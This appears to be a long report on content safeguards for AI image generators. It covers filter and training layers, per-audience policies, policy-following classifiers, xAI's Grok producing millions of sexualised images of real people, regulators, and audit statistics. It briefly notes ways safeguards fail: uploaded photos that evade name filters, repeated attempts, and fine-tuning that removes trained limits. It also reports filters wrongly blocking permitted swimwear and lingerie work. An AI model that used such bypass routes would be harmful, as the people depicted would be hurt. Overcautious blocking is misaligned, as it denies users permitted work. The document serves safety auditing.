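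A good substitute also serves users better than a block. A teacher may be able to use an image of a battlefield without blood, but she can't use an error message. The European Union also judges safeguards against intimate images and CSAM against the state of the art, so a provider there that relied on filters alone would have to justify doing less than its competitors.

On balance, a hosted service should rely on filters for the final decision and train the language model to redirect requests where possible. It should use hard refusals more cautiously because they increased over-refusal so much in 2025. Redirection ought to interfere less with permitted requests, but OpenAI hasn't published an over-blocking rate for its image models that would show whether it does.

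### Assigning a category to a layer

A developer can ask the following questions about each category in its policy. If more than one answer applies, the category needs several layers.

1. Is the material illegal in every context? If so, use every layer available. Remove it from the training data, match uploads against known files, train the model to refuse, filter prompts and outputs, and act against accounts.
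2. Will the developer release the weights? If so, train the image network on whatever part of the category is visible.
3. Does the decision depend on a record, such as consent or an opt-out? If so, use a filter that can read the record, and decide in advance what happens when the record is missing.
4. Will the rule or its list of names change more often than the developer trains a new model? If so, keep it in a filter.
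5. Is there usually a permitted picture that would meet much of the user's need? If so, train the language model to produce that picture, and include the policy's exceptions in its training.
6. Can a harmless-looking prompt produce a violating picture? If so, add an output filter. If the wording alone settles the matter, a prompt filter is cheaper because it acts before the system draws anything.

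For a hosted service, the answers might look like this:

| Category | Main layer | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | All layers | Reports to the authorities |
| Intimate images without consent | Filter that reads the prompt, upload and consent record | Output filter, and removal of explicit training images |
| Sexual images of adults, if banned | Prompt and output filters | Data filtering |
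| Graphic violence | Redirection to a less graphic scene | Output filter |
| Hateful or extremist imagery | Redirection that allows educational uses | Output filter that also sees the prompt |
| Diagrams that assist wrongdoing | Redirection to general information | Output filter that reads text in pictures |
| Public figures who have opted out | Prompt filter with a current list | Output filter for recognisable faces |
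| Style of a living artist, if banned | Refusal or redirection by the language model | Prompt filter with a list of names |

The row for wrongdoing is the least certain, because OpenAI's weakest results on Images 2.5 were in that category. The text experiments give some reason to expect redirection to help. Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, with the older o3 on prompts about biological risks. They found that 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The models also differed in other ways, so training explains only part of that gap. A developer who wants the same benefit in images should have experts grade how much help each diagram gives, because in a count of violations a vague sketch and a working plan each count as one.

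The opt-out row can also fail because a prompt filter only finds the names on its list, and a user can upload the politician's photograph without naming her. To catch this, the operator needs to compare the uploaded face with stored pictures of people who opted out, even though they asked the company to leave them alone.

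## Setting different rules for different audiences

A school, a general image app and an adult art site can all use the same generator. If they share one set of weights, they also share every prohibition the developer trained into it, so only rules common to all three belong in the weights. Each product has to enforce its other rules separately, usually with filters.

Let $P_i$ be the set of images that product $i$ prohibits. The developer should train on the intersection of these sets, $T$, and each product then relies on filters alone for the remainder, $F_i$:

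$$T=\bigcap_i P_i,\qquad F_i=P_i\setminus T$$

| Category | School | General app | Adult site | Where to enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | Banned | Banned | Banned | Weights and all filters |
| Intimate images without consent | Banned | Banned | Banned | Weights if possible, and all filters |
| Extremist recruitment posters | Banned | Banned | Banned | Weights and all filters |
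| Explicit images of invented adults | Banned | Banned | Allowed | School and general filters |
| Graphic gore | Banned | Banned | Allowed | School and general filters |
| Alcohol advertising | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | School filter |
| Any picture of a child | Allowed | Allowed | Banned | Adult site's filter |

The first three rows make up $T$. Filters should cover them too, since training never stops every violation. The last row shows why audiences can't be ranked on a single scale from strict to lenient. An adult site has good reason to block every picture of a child, while a school regularly needs such pictures.

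Adding a permissive product weakens the protection of strict products that use the same model. Before an adult site joins, every product prohibits explicit images, so the developer can train the model not to draw them. Afterwards, a school that uses the model depends on its filter to block them. If the change raises the model's unsafe output rate before filtering from 2% to 20% on some set of prompts, the filter can miss only 1% of violations, instead of 10%, to keep the rate that reaches users at 0.2%.

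### When a shared ban removes a permitted product

All three products ban intimate images made without consent, so that rule is in the intersection. But consent isn't visible, so the developer has to train on a visible substitute, $V$. This is harmless to every product only if

$$V\subseteq P_i\quad\text{for every } i$$

The obvious substitute, all realistic nudity, fails this test because the adult site allows it. Training the model not to generate it would remove the adult site's product, but leaving it out of training would make filters the only safeguard for all three.

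A narrower rule might be acceptable instead. A developer could train the image network never to show more of a person's body than the uploaded photograph does, since the network receives both the photograph and the user's words when it makes an edit. The school and the general app would lose nothing, and the adult site would lose only performers who want such edits of their own pictures. The rule wouldn't cover a picture of a celebrity generated from text alone, and none of the training experiments described earlier tested a rule like this.

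Separate model versions avoid the conflict. The school and the general app could share a version trained without adult sexual content, and the adult site could use one trained without pictures of children. This follows Thorn's advice to keep the two kinds of picture apart, but it requires a second main training run and has the drawbacks Creţu and colleagues found when they filtered out pictures of children. Loading different add-ons into one base model takes less training. For example, a hosted service could load AlignGuard's sexual-content add-on for the school and leave it off for the adult site.

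### Settings that a customer can change

The simplest setting to adjust is a filter's threshold. Under the threshold rule given earlier, a school that considers a missed violation 19 times as bad as a wrongful block would block anything with at least a 5% probability of being a violation, while a horror-film studio that considers the two equally bad would set the threshold at 50%.

Changing the threshold makes a violence filter stricter or looser, but it doesn't change how the classifier ranks images. Any picture that passes a school's strict filter will also pass a studio's looser one. A medical publisher that wants to allow surgical wounds but block cartoon fights can't do so by changing the threshold if the classifier scores the wounds as more violent.

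Google lets businesses that use its Imagen generator adjust some content restrictions but not others. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* let customers choose how strictly to filter sensitive content, although changing some thresholds requires asking Google's account team. Another setting controls whether the model may draw people, faces and children. A furniture shop can block images of people altogether, while a customer that wants pictures of children may need Google's approval. The guidelines list no setting that permits prohibited content, and Google's use policies apply whatever settings the customer chooses. Customers can also receive scores for categories that Google doesn't filter, such as health, and could use them to build their own filters.

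Written instructions are more flexible than thresholds. A business can tell the language model that handles requests who its users are and what images they may have. For example, it can specify that pupils need accurate anatomy but no suggestive poses, a distinction that no threshold can express. However, the model may misapply the instructions, and they must stay within the developer's own policy.

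### Classifiers that read the policy

A filter could combine both advantages if it checked each image against a policy written in ordinary language. The operator would then change the text for each audience and keep the same classifier. LlavaGuard already accepts a written policy, but its nine categories are fixed. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, CVPR 2026) tested whether such classifiers can follow policies they weren't trained on.

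*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* took unsafe pictures from LlavaGuard's test set and used an image editor to make a safe version of each, changing as little as possible. In one pair, a weapon became a camera. People then labelled the pictures under five policies, from L1, which allows every picture in the set, to L5, which forbids even a kiss. According to the paper's supplement, Google's Gemini wrote all five policies. Some of the rules are strange, which is useful because a classifier can't pass by relying on common sense.

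For L1 the score is accuracy. For the other policies it is F1, which combines precision $A$ (the share of flagged pictures that really violate the policy) with recall $R$:

$$F_1=\frac{2AR}{A+R}$$

| Classifier | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | Published overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no safety training | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 48.7 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 16.1 | 13.6 | 32.6 | 66.0 | 52.3 | 32.8 |
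| LlavaGuard-7B | 49.2 | 16.7 | 31.8 | 66.1 | 64.6 | 44.2 |
| SafeGuard-VL | 44.1 | 20.3 | 35.2 | 70.4 | 64.7 | 45.6 |
| SafeGuard-VL, trained on edited pairs | 54.2 | 23.1 | 35.9 | 72.6 | 66.2 | 49.4 |

SafeGuard-VL, the team's classifier, is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model that can describe pictures. It is trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct verdicts under the policy it is given. QwenGuard learned from the same data by imitating model answers. QwenGuard scored 84.6 on LlavaGuard's own test but 32.8 on this one, so it had mostly memorised one policy.

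SafeGuard-VL clearly beats QwenGuard, but its best version hardly improves on the general model it started from. (The overall scores differ from plain averages of the five columns, which would be 50.4 and 49.3, but the gap is about as small either way.) The high scores under L5 are also less impressive than they look, because 59% of the pictures violate that policy. A program that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.59, recall of 1 and F1 of 74%, higher than any classifier in the table.

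In another experiment, the team trained the general model on one policy at a time. After imitation training on L1, it labeled every picture safe, scoring 100% under L1 and zero under the other four policies. Imitation training on L5 raised the L5 score from 70.3 to 84.4 but lowered accuracy under L1 to 40.7%. Reinforcement learning on L5 raised the L5 score only to 72.9 and lowered L1 accuracy to 42.4%. A classifier trained on the school's rules will probably keep applying some of them after a developer gives it the adult site's policy.

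F1 doesn't directly show whether a classifier changes its verdict when the policy changes. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) measures this with 2,000 questions about 265 pictures, all but three of which are allowed in some questions and banned in others. The test pairs questions that concern the same picture but have different correct answers, and gives credit only if the classifier gets both right. A classifier that always blocks would be right about half the time but score zero on these pairs.

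| Classifier | Accuracy, policy families used to train PolicyShiftGuard | Accuracy, new policies | Pair score, average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGuard-VL | 55.8% | 51.0% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6% | 68.9% | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.1% | 78.3% | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3% | 69.9% | 72.1 |
| People | 88.0% | 90.0% | Not given |

SafeGuard-VL almost never changed its answer correctly. PolicyShiftGuard did much better because Song and colleagues trained it on matched pairs, in which policy $q^+$ bans a picture and policy $q^-$ allows the same one. Part of its loss is

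$$\max\big(0,\;m-[s(q^+)-s(q^-)]\big)$$

where $s$ is the classifier's score for "unsafe" and $m$ is the gap the developer wants. If $m=1$ and the two scores are 0.7 and 0.5, the loss is 0.8, and it reaches zero only when the banning policy scores at least 1 higher. When the team removed this term, the average F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2.

On new policies, however, Gemini was right more often, and people were right more often still. The test concentrates on borderline pictures, so error rates on ordinary traffic would be lower, and newer commercial models may do better. But a business that writes an unusual policy can't yet assume that any classifier will follow it. PolicyShiftGuard is faster, though, taking 0.16 seconds per picture compared with about 6 seconds for Gemini.

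Another design could adapt the method Song and colleagues used to label their data. Three models listed visible facts about each picture, such as exposed body parts or a medical setting, and a majority vote settled disagreements. A fixed rule for each policy then turned the facts into a verdict. In production, an operator could run one detector for all its products and give each product a short rule. The rules would be exact, but the detector could still get the facts wrong, and a new rule might need a fact it doesn't detect.

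### Teenagers, adults and proof of age

To apply different rules to minors and adults, an operator needs a way to tell them apart. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI automatically gives this version to anyone who states an age from 13 to 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18.

ChatGPT's age estimate can override the date of birth on an account. IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's support page, lists the signals used, including the topics a person discusses, the hours and frequency of use, and the age of the account. The teenage version limits violence, gore, sexual or romantic role play, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy eating. It also warns teenagers who try to upload private or sensitive pictures, according to NBC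 Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). This warning protects the person pictured as well as the viewer.

An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can send a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company, and OpenAI removes the limits if Persona confirms that the person is 18 or over. Teenagers mistaken for adults have a reason not to report the error, so an operator that judged its age estimates by the number of appeals would miss these cases.

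Adults can't yet unlock erotic content in ChatGPT by proving their age. OpenAI had signalled that it might allow such content for adults once it could keep minors out. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that the plan had no launch date after repeated delays and that the existing restrictions still applied. It describes the plan mainly as a change to conversations, so an adult mode might not include images even if it launches.

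Business customers get more choice than individual users, but mostly of the kind Google offers for Imagen, where customers can adjust filters within limits Google sets. None of the major hosted services described so far lets customers pay for an exemption from the bans on sexual images of children or on intimate images made without consent.

### Grok

xAI took a more permissive approach. In summer 2025 the company gave its chatbot Grok an image generator with a "spicy mode" that could produce adult content, Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews. Grok also has a public account on the social network X, which xAI owns, and users there can ask it to alter a picture in someone else's post. From late December, large numbers of them asked it to undress people in real photographs or put them in bikinis, and the account posted the results in public.

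*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. Analyses differ on how many were sexualised.

The first of the three counts was Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026), for the nonprofit AI Forensics. It used a Gemini model to check 20,000 images for people in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis, and a manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions. For The New York Times, Conger and colleagues used one model to find images of women and another to detect sexual content, then reviewed a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, found 12,995 sexualised images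 in a random sample of 20,000, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

| Analysis | Images examined | What it counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% | None |
| The New York Times | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
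| CCDH | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |

The two totals are compatible, because the CCDH included men and children, covered two more days and counted swimwear. Other figures differ more. TechSpot reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh put the sexualised share at 85%. Indicator cites the detection company Copyleaks, which gave a much lower estimate of about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December. Copyleaks called its estimate conservative and based it only on the images it observed.

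The large counts cover sexualised images, many of them abusive. They aren't counts of illegal images, because none of them measures consent and most of the images might fall outside the European definition of intimate images. A bikini usually covers the body parts listed in that definition, however humiliating the picture is to the woman in it.

The estimate for children is the least certain. The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of likely children and extrapolated to about 23,000. Sampling error gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, not counting errors in judging age. Bouchaud found that 2% of images showed people who looked 18 or younger, and a manual search of those found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing. Some appeared to show children under five.

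### What xAI changed

On 9 January xAI restricted image generation on X to paying users, while the separate Grok app stayed open to everyone, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Conger and colleagues date the change to 8 January. Requiring payment made users easier for the company to identify but didn't change what the model would generate. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* found that verified accounts made 22% of the images before the restriction and virtually all of them afterwards.

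On 14 January X announced that no user could ask Grok's account on X for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". This rule is wider than the European list and easier to apply, since a labeller can see whether someone is wearing a bikini. AI Forensics found that the share of images with people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to under 10% by 13 and 14 January, so much of the drop seems to predate the announcement. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

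xAI applied the rule to Grok's X account, where the public could see the pictures, but not to Grok's app or website, where people made them in private. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the app and website produced far more explicit pictures than the X account did, including full nudity, and that on 19 January its researchers were still finding generated images of people they suspected were minors. A ban on undressing real people applies to every audience, so it should be enforced in every product and trained into the model as far as a visible substitute allows.

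OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) records a Reuters report from February that Grok still produced sexualised images of people without their consent. In June, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). xAI removed the links WIRED had found. Hosting existing images is a different failure from generating new ones, but an operator that controls both the generator and the website can fix either.

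### Regulators and courts

Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had started investigations by late January. Some countries, notably Malaysia, also imposed bans, and lifted some of them after xAI added safeguards, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026).

The British case shows how slow enforcement can be. The regulator Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January and had made no findings on Grok by 14 October, when it last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). By then it had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate image abuse and CSAM. It had also discovered that accounts without proof of age could sometimes open age-restricted pornography on X, a fault unrelated to Grok that the company then fixed. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million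 or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

X is easier to regulate under British law than the Grok app. The law firm Katten says the Online Safety Act treats AI pictures shared on a social network like any other post. A chatbot falls outside the Act if it only lets users interact with the chatbot itself, doesn't search several websites and can't generate pornography. An app with an adult mode doesn't meet the last condition. Still, *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, from Digital Watch, reports Ofcom's warning that the law limits its power to act on sexual deepfakes from standalone chatbots. The European Union's ban, by contrast, applies to the company that provides the generator.

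Musk's company sued the CCDH in 2023 over the data behind an earlier study of hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending when the CCDH published its Grok estimate. The appeal's outcome matters for anyone who wants to check an operator's claims, because outside counts were the main evidence of what Grok was producing.

### Should generators make adult content at all?

The case for allowing explicit images begins with adults' freedom to make and see legal pictures. An explicit image of an invented adult has no identifiable victim, and nudity is central to much of art. A company whose tools make billions of images a week also has unusual power over what artists can produce, and artists have no one to appeal to when a ban is built into the model's weights. Broad bans can also make permitted pictures worse, as users of Stable Diffusion 2.0 found when they tried to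 generate images of people.

Opponents are more concerned with the people depicted. Age checks can confirm that the user is an adult, but not that the person in the picture agreed. On X, 97.5% of replies that invoked Grok were under someone else's post, and only 6% of its images showed recognisable public figures, so most of the people affected were probably ordinary users. Imran Ahmed, head of the CCDH, called the result "industrial-scale abuse of women and girls".

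Ease of use affects how many such pictures are made, even if, as defenders can answer, determined people will find another tool. Marsh agrees in *Sexualized images on X*, written for AlgorithmWatch, that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok. But Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images in nine days, and users needed only simple requests to get them. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. Videos and single images aren't equivalent, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain.

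The argument from freedom mostly concerns images of invented or consenting people, but most of the harm in the Grok case came from edited photographs of real people. A hosted adult service can therefore offer much of what its users want if it generates images from text, blocks the names of real people and accepts photographs only with a consent record. Some invented faces will still resemble real people. An open-weight adult model is much harder to defend because users can add photo editing and remove the block on names, and the developer would never learn whose pictures they used.

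## Auditing whether the policy holds

Outside groups had to use samples of Grok's public posts to estimate what it was producing, after the pictures had started to spread. An audit is meant to find such failures before users do. The auditor, who may work for the developer or another company, sends the system a planned set of requests and has judges compare the pictures with the policy. Much of the difficulty is in using the resulting counts to draw conclusions about requests that nobody tried.

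### Fixing the version under test

An audit result applies only to the combination of policy, model and filters tested. Before sending the first request, the auditor should record the policy text, the exact weights, the filters and their thresholds, any instructions to the language model, and settings such as guidance strength. An outside auditor of a hosted model can't see most of this, and the operator may change it during the audit. To check for changes, the auditor can send the same small set of requests at the start and at the end. If the outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the system probably changed in between.

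Fixing the policy in advance also stops people from settling doubtful cases after they have seen the totals. If 3,000 pictures include 20 clear violations and 40 doubtful ones, the violation rate is 0.7% without the doubtful ones and 2% with them, and someone who has seen those totals could easily choose the rate they prefer.

### Adversarial and ordinary requests

An audit needs adversarial prompts to find violations and ordinary requests to find over-blocking. The adversarial set should cover every category in the policy and include both text requests and image edits, because a model can perform well on one and fail on the other. The ordinary set should come from real traffic, with personal details removed. For a new product, prospective users can write these requests.

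Permitted requests that resemble prohibited ones, such as anatomy or swimwear, are too rare in most traffic to measure well. The auditor can collect extra ones and then weight them back to their true share. If borderline requests make up 2% of traffic and the system blocks 20% of them, along with 0.5% of everything else, the overall rate of over-blocking is

$$0.02\times20\%+0.98\times0.5\%\approx0.9\%$$

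That average would look acceptable to most companies, though one in five of the people with a borderline request would disagree.

Some adversarial prompts must stay hidden from the people who train the model. Developers train on the failures that a test reveals, so the model may then pass that test without improving much on other requests. The final round of testing therefore needs new prompts.

### Calibrating the judges

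A classifier can judge thousands of pictures cheaply, but its own errors may be larger than the rate the auditor is trying to measure. Let $q$ be the share of pictures the judge flags, $R$ its recall and $f$ the share of permitted pictures it wrongly flags. The true share of violations, $v$, is then

$$v=\frac{q-f}{R-f}$$

If a judge flags 3% of pictures and has 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate, the true violation rate is 1.1%. If its false-alarm rate is 1% instead, the true violation rate is 2.2%. A difference of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate doubles the estimate, which helps explain why the judges in *No Safe Dose* disagreed so widely.

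The auditor can estimate $R$ and $f$ from pictures that people have labelled. These pictures need to resemble the ones in the test, because a judge that works well on photographs may do badly on oil paintings.

Another approach is to have people check the classifier's work during the audit. Suppose the classifier flags 90 of 3,000 pictures and reviewers confirm 30 of them as violations. They also check a random 500 of the 2,910 unflagged pictures and find one violation, which suggests about six among all the unflagged pictures. The estimated total is then 36 violations, or 1.2% of the pictures. But one violation in a sample of 500 is weak evidence, and the classifier could plausibly have missed as many as 28. Checking more of the unflagged pictures would make the estimate more precise.

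Reviewers should not know which model version made an image. To judge intimate images, they need the prompt, any uploaded image and any consent record, for the reasons given in the section on writing categories.

### What a count of violations can show

Even a perfect score leaves room for failure. If each trial has a probability $r$ of producing a violation, and the trials are independent, the chance of finding none in $n$ trials is

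$$(1-r)^n$$

With 3,000 trials, this chance falls to 5% when $r$ is about 0.1%. Zero violations in 3,000 trials therefore rule out rates above roughly 0.1% with 95% confidence, but a rate just below that would still mean nearly 10,000 violations in 10 million similar requests. A handy approximation for the limit is $3/n$. The table gives the highest rate that remains plausible for several results:

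| Trials | No violations found | One found | Three found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.77% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.26% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% | 0.026% |

Dividing the trials by category can leave few in each. If OpenAI's extremism set for Images 2.5 did contain only 39 prompts, its result of zero is compatible with a true rate of 7.4%. Reporting by category is still right because an average can hide a complete failure in one category, but each category needs its own interval and enough prompts to make that interval useful.

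These limits rest on assumptions that real audits often break:

- The judge misses nothing. If its recall is 80%, the limit of 0.10% becomes 0.125%.
- The trials are independent. Ten pictures from one prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than ten pictures from ten prompts.
- The prompts are a random sample of the requests the claim covers. Adversarial prompts never are, because they come from whatever the testers thought of.

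A standard correction deals with repeated pictures. With $m$ pictures per prompt and a correlation $\rho$ between them, $n$ pictures are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If an auditor draws ten pictures from each of 300 prompts and $\rho$ is 0.3, the 3,000 pictures are worth 811, and a clean result allows a rate of nearly 0.4%. No formula corrects for the last assumption. A determined user isn't a random draw from the auditor's list, and may think of something that isn't on it.

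Such a user can also keep trying. The earlier formula for repeated attempts, $1-(1-r)^n$, gives a 95% chance of at least one success in 299 independent attempts if each has a 1% chance of succeeding. A person could make that many attempts by hand in an afternoon, and a program could make them much faster.

Whether the attempts are independent depends on how violations are spread across prompts. A 1% violation rate can mean that every prompt has a 1% chance of producing a violation on each try, or that one prompt in a hundred produces a violation every time. Someone who picks a prompt at random and repeats it 299 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one violation in the first case and a 1% chance in the second. Trying 299 different prompts once each gives a 95% chance in both cases. An auditor should therefore generate several images per prompt and report both the overall violation rate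 and how many prompts ever produced a violation.

### With and without the filters

The auditor should run the adversarial set with the filters off and then check which violations each filter would have caught, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT Images 2.0. The unfiltered results show what someone with the weights would get, and the filtered results show what a customer would get. Anyone testing a hosted service from outside sees only the filtered results, so they can't tell whether a good result comes from the model or from a filter that might later fail.

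Results on adversarial prompts don't show what a filter will do to ordinary traffic, where violations are rare. Take 10 million requests, of which 0.1% violate the policy, and a filter with 96% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. It stops 9,600 of the 10,000 violations and blocks 1% of the other 9,990,000 requests, which is 99,900. More than ten permitted requests fail for each violation the filter stops. The calculation assumes that error rates measured in a test also hold on live traffic, and that someone knows how common violations are, which matters a great deal:

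| Share of requests that violate | Violations stopped | Violations missed | Permitted requests blocked | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 960 | 40 | 99,990 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9,600 | 400 | 99,900 | 9% |
| 1% | 96,000 | 4,000 | 99,000 | 49% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would help more than any plausible gain in recall. If 0.1% of 10 million requests were violations, it would reduce wrongful blocks to 9,990 and make about half of all blocks correct. To show that the rate is that low, the auditor would need to test about 3,000 ordinary requests and find no wrongful blocks.

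### Who gets blocked by mistake

Over-blocking tends to affect particular trades and bodies. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user from the lingerie and sleepwear industry wrote that Google's image model had worked well for the business for months, then began refusing ordinary product pictures. The user reported that text-only requests for beach swimwear or a nightgown also failed. Another user, who was building a virtual try-on tool for shoppers, found that it worked for office wear but often failed for sleepwear and beachwear.

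Complaints like these show that a problem exists, but they don't show how common it is because people whose requests succeed have no reason to post. The users who complained also couldn't tell whether Google had changed the policy, a threshold or the model. With an audit that used a fixed set of permitted swimwear requests, Google would have been able to measure the change on the day it happened.

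The auditor can look for unequal treatment by sending pairs of requests that differ only in the person, for example the same swimsuit on a thin woman and on a fat one, or on a woman and a man. What counts is the number of pairs in which the system blocks only one of the two. If it blocks only the first person in $b$ pairs and only the second in $c$ pairs, McNemar's test uses

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

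and a value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the system treated both alike. Say that in 1,000 pairs it blocks both people 20 times, only the first 60 times and only the second 30 times. The rates are 8% and 5%, and the statistic is $30^2/90=10$, which is strong evidence of a real difference. The average rate of 6.5% would have concealed it.

OpenAI's early data filter and its later refusals about body shape and eyes, both described earlier, give good reason to run this test. But an auditor who finds a difference has to check the policy before blaming the classifier, because some differences come from the rule itself. The European list of intimate parts, for example, includes exposed female breasts but not male ones, so a system that follows it should treat a topless man and a topless woman differently.

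### Repeating the audit

Any change to the system can invalidate an audit's result, even a change that isn't meant to affect safety. *No Safe Dose* found that harmless fine-tuning raised the unsafe output of every model it tested. Similarly, if a new feature accepts uploaded photographs, users can request prohibited images in ways that a text-only audit didn't test. A developer can run a short fixed test after each small change and repeat the full audit after further training, a policy revision or the addition of a new kind of input.

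Hosted services can't treat the matter as closed either, since outside researchers still obtained explicit images from leading hosted models in October 2026.

An auditor needs about 4,700 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a violation rate has halved from 1% to 0.5%. Using the same prompts on both versions can reduce that number. A few hundred prompts are enough to reveal a very high violation rate, but not to show that one release is slightly safer than the last.

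### The FLUX.2 tests

Black Forest Labs tested its FLUX.2 family both during training and at the end, and published the results in February in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026). It had commissioned Cinder, an outside testing company, to examine five open-weight models: FLUX.2 [dev], with 32 billion parameters, and four [klein] models with 4 to 9 billion.

The developer had already filtered its training data for nudity, pornography and known CSAM. It worked with the Internet Watch Foundation on the known CSAM. The foundation gives members a list of more than 2.7 million hashes, as IWF (2025) announced when the developer joined. The developer then fine-tuned the model in several rounds to suppress concepts that could lead to NCII or CSAM. Cinder tested early, intermediate and final checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, so the developer could see what each round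 had changed and adjust the next one.

The tests used about 3,800 prompts, covering text requests and image edits. For NCII, human labellers considered whether the picture showed someone undressed and whether that person was still identifiable from the prompt, the uploaded pictures or general knowledge. For CSAM, they considered apparent age, nudity anywhere in the frame and other sexual or abusive features. They also recorded how a model had avoided a violation, for example by ignoring the request or cropping the picture. This helps the people training the model, because a model that crops has learned something different from one that keeps the person dressed.

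According to Black Forest Labs, the fine-tuning reduced violations by 77% to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints. If an early checkpoint had failed on 200 of 1,000 prompts, the final model would fail on 4 to 46. The released models also had less than a tenth as many violations as other popular open-weight models, including those from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The [klein] models did best, which matters because the company expects people to run them most widely on their own computers.

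Before releasing [dev], Black Forest Labs commissioned another outside test, of the same kind as Cinder's, on the exact checkpoint it proposed to publish. This round used about 2,800 prompts and included other companies' models, and the company approved the release based on the results.

The published figures are hard to interpret. The company reports each model's violation rate relative to that of the worst model, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, so a model with a tenth of that rate could still have a high one. Models that can't edit pictures took only the text tests, so not all models were compared on the same prompts. The company gives the total number of prompts but doesn't break it down by model or type of harm, or say whether the final round used new prompts. If it reused prompts whose failures had guided the fine-tuning, the reduction would overstate the improvement on other requests.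 The company also gives no figure for over-blocking.

The result is still plausible. Chance is unlikely to explain a reduction of 77% or more if the initial number of violations was reasonably large. People rather than a classifier did the labelling, and the result is better evidence about current models than academic tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4. But the developer chose the tester, the competitors and the numbers to publish, and outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

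The most serious gap is in testing altered weights. Black Forest Labs says the evaluation couldn't directly measure how well the safeguards survive fine-tuning or add-ons such as LoRAs. The company expects that bypassing them will take more expertise, data and computing power than with other models. That may be right, but a developer could easily test it by repeating Li and colleagues' check with a few dog pictures.

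Black Forest Labs also reports that follow-up tests with Cinder suggested ordinary moderation could remove nearly all the remaining violations. Moderation helps only where somebody runs it. The licence for [dev] requires filters or manual review, and Black Forest Labs says it may check known deployers at random. It released the two smallest [klein] models under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that doesn't restrict what people generate. The trained safeguards matter most for those two models, and an audit of altered copies would be more useful than another round of test prompts.

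### Material that testers can't lawfully make

Auditors usually test a policy by trying to make the model violate it. If the test produces a sexual image of a child, it may be a crime, because most countries ban making or possessing such images whatever the reason. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that existing law either prevents companies from testing whether a model can produce CSAM, extreme pornography or NCII, or exposes them to significant legal risk if they try. As a result, it says, developers can't identify when safeguards fail or verify that a fix works. Black Forest Labs included CSAM in Cinder's tests but doesn't explain what legal arrangements covered that part.

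Testers without such arrangements have to use stand-ins. Creţu and colleagues replaced the prohibited combination with a child wearing glasses. A developer can also measure separately how often a model draws explicit images of adults and how often it draws children. These rates don't show how often the model would combine the two, but a model that can't draw one of them is less likely to produce both together. Prompt filters are easier to test because the test can stop before the system makes an image. Testing output filters requires real examples, so only organisations that may lawfully hold the material can do it.

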